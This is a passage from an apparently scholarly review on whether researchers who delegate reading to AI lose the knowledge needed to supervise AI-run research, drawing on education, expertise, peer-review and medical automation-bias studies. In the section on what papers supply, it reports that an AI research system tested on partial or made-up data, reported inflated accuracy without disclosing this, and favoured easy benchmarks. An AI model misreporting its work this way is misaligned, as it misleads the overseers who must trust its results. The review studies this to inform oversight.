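
### What happens when the AI is taken away

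Researchers might also approach their next task differently after relying on AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on this with 1,222 people. In the reading experiment, participants answered questions about short texts from SAT practice materials. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first five questions, and the other worked alone. Liu and colleagues then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three further questions.

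Among the 168 people in the analysis, those who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly, and those who had worked alone answered 89%. The AI group also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% in the other group. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as skipped if it came within five seconds, since nobody could have read the text in that time.

The experiment shows that the AI users read less well, or less willingly, after having answers available for about ten minutes. It does not show that they knew less, because the final questions did not depend on what they had learned earlier. If the same happens to a supervisor, the worst time to check an agent's paper closely may be right after reading an AI-written survey. But Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and paid them a fixed amount, so the effect might fade within an hour or disappear when people care about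 the result. They note that they do not know how long it lasts.

The two other experiments used fractions. In the first, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% in the control group. Liu and colleagues realised that their exclusion method could have left more weak solvers in the AI group, because some participants had passed the entry standard with the AI's help. They repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in how many problems people skipped no longer was.

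The second fractions experiment also suggests the way people use AI matters. About 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these participants solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated from the start. The groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

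In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar pattern among people more like researchers. They asked 52 software engineers to complete programming tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant, and afterwards everyone took a quiz without it. The engineers who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked without it. The gap was largest on questions about diagnosing errors in code.

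This result is the most relevant to supervision, since part of a supervisor's job is finding out why something is wrong. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the engineers without AI learned from running into errors and fixing them. An AI assistant that prevents or fixes errors removes that practice. A literature review offers comparable practice when two papers disagree and the reader has to work out why, but the participants in this experiment were not reviewing papers.

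Here too, scores varied widely with how engineers used the AI. Those who had it write or debug most of their code averaged below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked conceptual questions, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged 65% or more, about as well as the group without AI. Some let the AI write the code first and then questioned it until they understood the result, which is the closest parallel to a researcher who requests a survey and then asks why the papers disagree. But the study had only 52 engineers, so each of these subgroups was very small, and the participants had again chosen their own approach.

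### Evidence that AI helps people learn

The broader research on AI in education has found more positive results than these experiments. *The calculator analogy* describes four meta-analyses from 2025, which mostly associated language models with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge.

*The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* reviews only randomised trials. In 12 trials with 955 participants, personalised learning aids based on language models raised knowledge scores by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile. But results varied so much between trials that the effect in a new one could plausibly be anywhere from a large loss (−0.81) to a very large gain (1.88). The review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low.

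Some of the reported gains may not be learning. Deng and others, in a review cited by Kreijkes and colleagues, warn that better results may reflect the quality of what the AI writes. In several of the studies they reviewed, students could still use the AI during the assessment. Those scores measure how well students work with AI, but a supervisor sometimes has to notice that something is wrong before she knows what to ask.

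Trials that remove the AI before the test have found both gains and losses in learning. Liu and colleagues cite two that found losses. In one, by Bastani and others, high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. In the other, by Barcaui, undergraduates had lasting losses after AI-assisted coursework.

These findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the AI replaces. A learning aid often adds explanations or exercises to a course that students are taking anyway, whereas an AI literature review replaces reading that the researcher would otherwise have done. The positive results are a good reason to reject the idea that AI generally makes people learn less, but we can infer little from them about how much someone learns by reading the AI's review and none of the papers.

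### Can students and programmers stand in for researchers?

None of the experiments above tested researchers or doctoral students reading literature in their own field. The participants were school pupils, university students, online volunteers and software engineers, and most of them spent less than two hours on unfamiliar or everyday topics. How well the results apply to a researcher depends mainly on how much she already knows.

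An established researcher can connect new information to what she already knows. If a survey mentions that a probe reached 97% accuracy on a certain dataset, she may remember how the dataset was made and who criticised it. Even a single sentence can then prompt the kind of thinking that helps her remember the result. *Reimagining plant science training in the era of generative artificial intelligence* cites a study in which students who knew less about a topic at the start learned less with language models than students who knew more. This suggests that the experiments overstate what experts would lose by reading summaries in their own specialism.

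In Etkin and colleagues' study, the stronger readers lost the most, probably because they would have taken more from the full text. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the argument above, because those participants were good at reading, not knowledgeable about the passages. A trained researcher who moves into a new subfield, like the newcomer in the invented case, resembles them more than she resembles an established expert. She can read a difficult paper well, but she doesn't yet know enough to see what a summary has left out.

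The software engineers are also a fairly good match for a newcomer. They were skilled people learning something new within their own profession, and Shen and Tamkin tested their understanding rather than their memory for isolated facts. The main difference is that programmers get error messages that reveal their misunderstandings, whereas a researcher who misunderstands a paper may not find out. This could make AI summaries riskier for her, or it could mean that she learns less from ordinary reading than programmers learn from unaided coding, and so loses less by delegating it.

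Researchers also have stronger reasons to learn than most participants had. Someone paid a few dollars to write about vegetable gardens has little need to remember the subject, whereas a researcher expects to use what she reads. She may take notes, question the AI or open the most important papers. The follow-up requests that Liao and colleagues found in scientists' ChatGPT messages suggest that scientists already do some of this. But researchers are also short of time, and they often request a survey to avoid reading the papers.

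The effects over a research career are harder to judge, because Kreijkes and colleagues tested people after only three days and Yang and colleagues after only two weeks. A researcher meets the same ideas repeatedly in papers, talks, arguments with colleagues and her own failed experiments, which could make up for much of what she forgets from any one summary. But if she and her colleagues all rely on similar surveys, they may all miss the details those surveys leave out.

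The evidence that people learn less is therefore strongest for a newcomer who reads an AI survey instead of the papers and does nothing further with it. She will probably learn less than if she had worked through some of the papers herself, though she might learn at least as much as someone who searched the web and skimmed. An experienced researcher who uses AI to keep up with a field she knows probably loses less, but this is much less certain. No experiment here tested whether she forgets what she already knew. She is still a newcomer to anything published since she stopped reading papers herself, including any problems that others have since found in the methods she trusts.

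## What knowledge does it take to catch an error in research?

A gap in a supervisor's reading only matters if the missing knowledge would have helped her notice an error. For more than fifty years, psychologists have studied how experts notice things, and medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers found. The psychology research gives good reason to expect knowledge to matter, but the journals' experiments provide little information about what their reviewers had read.

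### How experts recognise a problem

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon compared a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. When the position came from the middle of a real game, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first attempt, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared. His advantage came from the many familiar groupings he had stored, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and not from a better memory in general. He saw the board as a few of these groupings rather than as two dozen separate pieces. Later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards, perhaps because some familiar groupings turn up by chance.

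A supervisor who knows a field may read a paper in a similar way. She recognizes a standard experiment and notices its one odd feature, while a newcomer sees forty details and has no reason to look at any one more closely than the rest.

Experts also classify problems differently from novices. For *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked physics PhD students and undergraduates to sort textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as springs or sloping planes. The PhD students would group a spring problem with a sloping-plane problem if conservation of energy solved both.

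This second result partly weakens the worry about delegated reading. The problem in the invented probe paper, an irrelevant feature that always accompanies the thing to be detected, also occurs in image classifiers. Some that seemed to recognise pneumonia in X-rays had partly learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. A supervisor who knew about the problem from the X-ray case might spot it in the probe paper without having read anything about probes.

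Neither experiment asked anyone to find an error. The experts had gained their knowledge through years of playing chess and solving problems, and only partly through reading.

### When to trust a sense that something is wrong

Experienced researchers sometimes distrust a result before they can say why. Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how fire commanders make good decisions in seconds, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that such intuitions deserve trust under two conditions. The environment has to be regular, so that the cues an expert can see predict what happens, and the expert needs long practice with quick and clear feedback to learn what those cues mean. Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well, but picking individual shares does not, however experienced the investor is. Kahneman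 and Klein also warned that people's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

Some parts of research meet both conditions. A researcher who trains models sees hundreds of loss curves, which plot a model's error during training. A sudden jump usually has one of a few causes, and she can often find out which one within a day, so her feeling that a training run has gone wrong is probably worth acting on.

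A reviewer who approves a paper may never learn whether its conclusion was true, or may learn only decades later. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of Dan Shechtman, who observed a crystal pattern with fivefold symmetry in 1982. An established theorem seemed to rule the pattern out, and other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years. Shechtman won the Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation. His critics' knowledge of the field made a correct result look wrong. Feedback is probably even poorer in alignment research, where an unsafe system may pass every test that people think of.

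A supervisor therefore has reason to be careful with her hunches about a conclusion. She has a stronger basis for doubt when she can name the problem she suspects, because then she or a colleague can check for it.

### What papers leave out

The sense that a result looks wrong is a form of tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the example of picking out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to explain how. Bisht and colleagues apply the idea to laboratory work. An experienced researcher may recognise that a curve has the wrong shape, or know which published recipes work only after undocumented adjustments. In battery research, some measurements of how well a material conducts ions actually reflect the shape of the sample, and the people who know which ones have not always written it down.

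If tacit knowledge is missing from papers, people can't get it by reading them. The best-known evidence for this is in *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins's study of laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, after a Canadian laboratory had announced it. None succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had built a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff moves. Contact with a go-between who had never built one did not help. Collins later described one reason. A wire in the circuit had to be short, and some builders had kept it short without realising that this mattered, so they could not have mentioned it in a paper.

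If researchers acquire tacit knowledge by running experiments and talking to people who run them, they won't lose much of it by delegating their reading. This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the worry about delegating literature review. Researchers would lose far more by delegating the experiments, which many of them are also doing.

A supervisor, though, only has to judge what someone else reports about the laser, and Collins's later research suggests that this takes less hands-on practice than building one. He spent years talking with physicists who study gravitational waves, but never did an experiment in the field. He then answered a set of technical questions about it, and a panel of those physicists compared his answers with a real physicist's. Most of them could not tell which were which. Collins called this ability interactional expertise and attributed it to spending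 time with the physicists. In his view, reading alone gives a weaker kind of knowledge, partly because readers can't tell from the papers which ones specialists take seriously.

Reading and conversation are hard to separate in practice. A newcomer who has struggled through three papers on probes has something specific to ask a colleague and will understand more of the answer. We can't tell from Collins's studies how much she would learn from the same conversation after reading only a survey.

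### What papers do supply

Papers contain plenty of knowledge that is not tacit at all, and some of it is useful for catching errors.

Research papers record known failures, such as a dataset with wrong labels or a method that stops working when someone changes the prompt. They also contain rival explanations for results. A reader who has seen one team attribute an improvement to a new method, and another team get the same improvement just by training longer, will ask how long the next team trained. Disputes also help her judge which findings she can build on and which only one group has obtained.

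Researchers also learn from papers how large an effect usually is. If ten earlier methods each improved a score by one or two points, an improvement of eight points needs an explanation. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) gives an example, although it did not study readers. Luo and colleagues gave two AI systems that conduct research and write papers an invented classification task, and secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would still disagree with the flipped labels, so an honest test should not have given an accuracy much above 80% or 70%. One of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, reported 97% or more in 4 of its 20 runs. It had often tested its method on only part of the data, or on data it had made up, and the finished papers sometimes did not mention this.

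A score of 100% proves that something went wrong, but a reader who doesn't know about the flipped labels would take it for an excellent result. Luo and colleagues knew because they had flipped the labels themselves. In ordinary research, a supervisor would learn about such a limit on the score from an earlier paper that had checked the dataset.

Researchers publish few negative results, so the literature is an incomplete record of what fails. Bisht and colleagues cite an experiment by Raccuglia and others, who trained a model on failed chemical reactions from unpublished records. The model predicted which conditions would produce new compounds of a certain type better than experienced chemists did. The chemists could not have learned about those failed reactions by reading published papers.

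### A gain on a flawed benchmark

An invented example shows how these kinds of knowledge differ. An AI agent delivers a paper on a new training method that raises a model's accuracy from 62% to 70% on a widely used benchmark of 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

Two years earlier, another team had examined the benchmark. In 200 of the questions, the right answer was much longer than the wrong ones, so a model could get them right just by choosing the longest option. In the other 800, the options were all about the same length. The earlier team showed that several celebrated improvements came entirely from those 200 questions. The agent's method happens to teach the model to prefer detailed answers, and splitting its results in the same way gives this:

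| Questions | Correct with the old method | Correct with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with a much longer right answer | 110 | 190 |
| 800 others | 510 | 510 |
| All 1,000 | 620 (62%) | 700 (70%) |

The new method shows no improvement on the 800 sound questions. But the agent's paper reports only the bottom row, where every number is correct.

Suppose the paper also contains two ordinary mistakes. The abstract reports a gain of nine points, but the results show eight. The agent tried fifty settings for the new method and only one for the old. Any careful reader can find the wrong number by comparing the abstract with the results. Noticing the unfair comparison takes some training in experimental method but no knowledge of this benchmark, as long as the paper reports how many settings the agent tried. Nothing in the paper, however, points to the flaw in the benchmark.

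A patient supervisor could find the error without having read the earlier paper. She could look at the questions that only the new method got right and might notice how long its answers were. But she could also spend the afternoon looking for ambiguous wording or for test questions that had leaked into the training data. If she knows the earlier paper, she can ask the agent to split the results by answer length and have the table within minutes.

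What she needs to know would also fit in one sentence of an AI survey, but remembering that sentence only vaguely might do harm. If she recalls only that the benchmark has a bad reputation, she may dismiss a different method whose gain would have held up on the 800 sound questions.

AI systems sometimes choose benchmarks badly. Luo and colleagues asked The AI Scientist v2 to pick four of twenty datasets without showing it how difficult each one was. The easiest of five difficulty levels accounted for 18% of its choices. When they also showed it the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones, that share rose to 47%. A supervisor who knew the field would probably recognise the easy datasets by name.

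Other flaws can't be detected from the paper alone, even by a supervisor who knows the literature well. If an agent runs thirty experiments and reports the best one, the paper may look the same as if it had run only that one. Luo and colleagues assembled AI research projects, half of them with one of four flaws: a poorly chosen benchmark, test data leaking into training, misuse of a metric, or selective reporting. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, to judge whether the flaw was present. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, about as good as guessing. When it also saw the code and the logs of the system's actions, it was right 74% of the time, though it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. People or a better model might have judged the papers alone more accurately. But for selective reporting, the logs should help a supervisor more than any amount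 of reading in the field.

### Errors planted in medical papers

Three groups of medical researchers have measured how many errors experts find when they review a paper unaided.

Godlee and others (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 returned a report. *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, by William Baxt and others, used a fictitious trial of a migraine drug with ten major errors, sent to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal in the same year. The largest experiment tested training for reviewers at the BMJ, a leading medical journal, using three papers with nine major errors each. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) described the experiment, and *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed which errors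 the reviewers had found.

| Experiment | Reviews | Weaknesses or major errors planted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and others | 221 | 8 | about 2 (25%) |
| Baxt and others | 203 | 10 | about 3.4 (34%) |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 per paper | 2.6 to 3.0 (29% to 33%) |

On average, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had planted. The experiments' results agree closely even though the papers and errors were different. About two thirds of Baxt's reviewers did not notice that the paper's results did not support its conclusions. The number of reviews in the largest experiment comes from *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review.

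These counts probably understate what the reviewers noticed. Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, received one of the doctored BMJ papers. In a letter to Times Higher Education, she recalled that she told the editors the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listed three, and offered a fuller review, which they never requested. She suspects that many reviewers did the same, since three fatal flaws are enough to reject a paper. Schroter and colleagues also accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper.

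Stopping early does not explain most of the missed errors. If it did, the reviewers who rejected the paper should have listed the fewest errors, but they found the most. In Baxt's experiment, reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors. The few who recommended acceptance found 17%, so they really had missed most of what was wrong with the paper. Schroter and colleagues found the same pattern. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected each paper had spotted its most frequently detected error, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it.

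Machine-learning reviewers may do no better. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at a major conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. That flaw may have been unusually hard to find, so the figure is not a general detection rate.

### Did training or experience help?

Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned BMJ reviewers to a day of training, a package of materials to study at home, or neither. In the next paper they reviewed, the two trained groups found an average of 3.0 and 3.1 of the nine major errors, and the control group found 2.1. Six months later, the advantage was no longer statistically clear. A Cochrane review of ten studies similarly concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

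One day of training is a poor substitute for years of study, and the findings on longer experience conflict. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in statistics or epidemiology wrote better reviews. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict higher ratings. Reviewers who had finished their training within the past ten years scored slightly higher than those who had finished earlier. These ratings measure error detection only indirectly, because an editor may rate a thorough and courteous review highly even if it misses a fatal error.

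None of this research isolates the effect of knowing the literature. Schroter and colleagues deliberately kept that knowledge out of their experiment by choosing trials about medical records and communication, which apply to every branch of medicine, so that reviewers would not struggle with an unfamiliar subject. That was sensible for testing training, but as a result the best-known evidence on detecting errors doesn't show whether specialists do better in their own field.

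Schroter and colleagues singled out errors about the context of a study as ones that editors should not expect reviewers to catch. Background reading might help with these, though the researchers did not compare well-read reviewers with others. Some reviewers also searched for related work and discovered that the test papers came from published articles. A few then realised that someone had tampered with the text and looked harder for errors, while others assumed that a published paper must be good and became less careful.

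### Errors in AI-written research

*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) provides the closest evidence that knowledge of the literature helps people check AI-written work. Thirteen experts looked for similarities to existing work in 50 research documents written by language models. They judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an earlier paper's method or borrowed heavily from it, and the researchers who wrote the earlier papers checked these findings. The documents did not acknowledge their sources, and automated plagiarism detectors failed to catch the copying.

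In earlier studies, experts had rated AI-generated ideas for novelty and feasibility. Gupta and Pruthi instead told their experts to look for copying, and that instruction may have mattered as much as the experts' knowledge. The study also had no comparison group of non-experts. Because a copied idea may still be correct, the study is evidence about judging novelty more than about catching false results. But automated checks cannot yet fully replace a well-read person. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the novelty checks that researchers tested this year missed earlier work that was scattered across several papers or absent from the collections the checks searched.

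A larger study suggests that specialist knowledge also prevents false alarms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms that the journals' reviewers and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed, compared with 48% of those by each paper's highest-rated human reviewer. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human reviewer. One of the three main causes was a weak grasp of the subfield's methods, which led them to object to things that specialists accept for good reason. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may know these conventions better.

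AI reviewers have also done well on planted errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested them on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that a structured version of GPT-5.5 found 81% of the errors planted in machine-learning papers. Neither benchmark tested people on the same papers, so we can't compare these rates directly with the human reviewers' 25% to 34%. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and a system that makes 50 or 70 comments on every paper has many chances to catch a planted error.

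All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. Litvak had deleted one paper's statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions. Without them, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and kept the best. No system pointed out that the statements were missing. These models were trained on far more of the psychology literature than any person could read, so noticing an omission seems to take a habit of checking for what should be there, as well as broad knowledge.

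Only one experiment comes close to testing delegated reading among reviewers. At ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, Kim, Deng and their co-authors randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work, but not to judge it. Scores and acceptance rates were almost identical under the two policies, and area chairs, who oversee the reviews, rated reviews under the permissive policy very slightly higher. This is weak evidence against the worry that delegated reading makes reviewers worse at catching errors. But the conference planted no errors, so a drop in detection could have gone unnoticed. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, which would have narrowed any difference between the groups.

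### How much depends on knowing the literature

A simple experiment could test whether reading earlier work helps people catch errors. Researchers could give the flawed-benchmark paper to two groups of equally skilled people, only one of which had read the earlier team's work, and count how many in each group caught the problem. Nobody appears to have done this, so the case for a link rests on studies of expertise in other fields, a few examples such as the complexity theorist who corrected Gemini's draft, and reasoning about cases like the benchmark.

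That argument is convincing for errors that earlier papers have documented but the new paper does not reveal. Knowing the literature probably helps very little in catching an arithmetic mistake, a bug in the code or an unreported experiment. How much a supervisor loses by delegating her reading therefore depends on how common the first type of error is in AI-run research. Litvak notes that nobody knows which errors are most common even in ordinary papers.

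Any loss in supervisors' ability to catch errors also starts from a low level. Suppose a well-read supervisor would find three of nine major errors, as the BMJ's reviewers did, and would recognise one of the three from an earlier paper. If she stopped reading papers and missed that one, her detection rate would fall from 33% to 22%, but she was already missing six of the nine. She could also keep her knowledge and still fail to use it, as very experienced radiologists have done when an AI system suggested the wrong reading of a mammogram.

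## Do doctors lose skill, or stop checking, when AI assists them?

Studies of doctors provide the best evidence on how working with AI affects experienced professionals, partly because clinics routinely record how often doctors find what they are looking for. Some studies test for skill loss by measuring how well doctors work without AI once they are used to it. Others test for automation bias by measuring how well doctors work when the AI they are using is wrong.

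### Colonoscopies without AI, during a period of AI use

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any growths, or polyps, that look risky. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Unlike the detection rates for errors planted in papers, it doesn't show how many patients' adenomas she missed, because nobody knows how many patients had them. AI tools draw a box around suspected polyps on the screen as the camera moves.

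*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The tool switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the 19 endoscopists still did many examinations without it. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

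Something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The endoscopists therefore saw a different mix of patients and may have worked faster. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the colon.

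In the second period, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, compared with 28.4% of those they had done without it a few months earlier. The lower rate could mean that AI made up for only part of a loss of skill. It could also mean that the new patients had fewer adenomas, or that endoscopists were busier and missed more both with and without AI.

However, the endoscopists found advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, at about the same rate before and after AI was introduced (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). Any loss of skill therefore seems to have mainly affected detection of the small adenomas that are easiest to overlook.

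### Colonoscopies after the AI is gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

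| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced endoscopists while they had it. Adjusting for differences between patients, neither they nor the experienced endoscopists performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Of the six experienced endoscopists, three found polyps more often than before and three less often.

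The experienced group showed no significant change, but the study was too small to estimate the change precisely. The results are compatible with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. A loss as large as the six points seen in Poland is therefore unlikely, but a loss of three or four points is plausible.

The results for the less experienced group are harder to interpret. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. That phase also came an average of 17 months after the first, and people who are still learning would normally improve in that time. If AI had slowed their progress, the before-and-after comparison might not show it.

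### Why the studies disagree

Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing. The Polish endoscopists did their unassisted examinations between days with AI, whereas the Norwegian endoscopists did theirs after AI was no longer available. An endoscopist who expects to have AI again the next day may pay less attention, then recover once she knows she will be working without it. In that case, AI would cause a temporary lapse in attention rather than a lasting loss of skill.

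A Japanese study suggests that timing does not explain the whole difference. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at a hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. As in Poland, endoscopists alternated between working with and without it. Across 4,712 examinations, their unassisted performance did not decline, and those who started with a detection rate of 25% or more improved.

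This is reassuring, but over three years, ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the study covered one hospital and no beginners, and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

The studies' results may also differ because of what they counted. The Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues left out polyps below 5 mm. If the Polish endoscopists mainly became worse at finding tiny adenomas, the Norwegian study would have missed the same decline. The Norwegian study also included people with inflammatory bowel disease, whom the Polish study excluded.

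The experienced Norwegian endoscopists may also have relied on the AI so little that removing it would hardly affect them. It did not raise their detection rate while they used it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some experienced doctors may dislike such tools.

Even if the Polish decline was real, it may not have been a simple loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and others in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation" instead. When a tool reliably spots polyps, endoscopists may practise spotting them less and put more effort into other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. That does no harm until the tool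 fails or is missing. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for proper trials.

The three studies leave open the possibility of a short-lived drop in vigilance among doctors who switch between working with and without AI, but they provide no good evidence of a lasting loss. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, says in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) that more research is needed to confirm the effect.

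There is even less evidence on whether AI prevents newcomers from acquiring the skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later independent work of endoscopists who had trained with AI with that of endoscopists who had trained conventionally. They concluded that training with AI improved later performance. But the study included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could easily account for the result.

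### When the AI gives a wrong answer

The evidence on automation bias is more consistent. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. The researchers chose a rating to show with each mammogram and presented it as the output of a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

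| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so a test with a reliable AI would not have shown the differences between them. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. This gives some support to the claim that knowledge helps a supervisor resist a machine's error, although there were only five very experienced radiologists.

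Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. Part of the gap between the two columns may exist because the correct suggestions helped them, rather than because the wrong ones misled them. An incorrect BI-RADS rating also does not always mean a missed cancer.

### When the AI misses something

A supervisor of AI research is likely to face a different kind of mistake, an omission. In the invented case of the lie-detecting probe, the survey contained no false statement about the probe's test data, but it gave no warning. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested what radiologists and other mammogram readers do when AI fails to mark a cancer.

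Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they examined the same cases with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The typical reader caught about ten of these (71%) without the AI and between five and six (39%) with it.

This is striking because the same people had found many of these cancers without help. They lost the benefit of their skill only while the AI was assisting them. Everyone did the unaided round first, so Taib and colleagues cannot rule out that something else changed between the rounds. But practice and memory of the cases should have helped in the second round.

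The set also included 14 healthy cases in which the AI had wrongly marked something as suspicious. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these alone and 39% with the AI, so they were not simply copying it. A weak warning may have reassured them, since the tool displayed a suspicion score and marked regions that scored as low as 10 out of 100. Or having AI may have made them less willing in general to call women back for more tests, which would produce both results.

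Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, argues from the eye-tracking data that readers missed cancers because they searched the images less thoroughly. Readers did look at fewer points per second on the cancers that the AI had missed, but only slightly fewer (0.44 compared with 0.47). Such a small change seems unlikely to have nearly halved the number of cancers found. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and, without a mark from the AI, decided that it was nothing.

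### Wrong advice from a language model

Reading a mammogram takes seconds and depends heavily on visual recognition. Diagnosing a patient from a written case is closer to judging a paper, because the doctor has to weigh several pieces of evidence and explain her conclusion. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested physicians in Pakistan on this kind of diagnosis.

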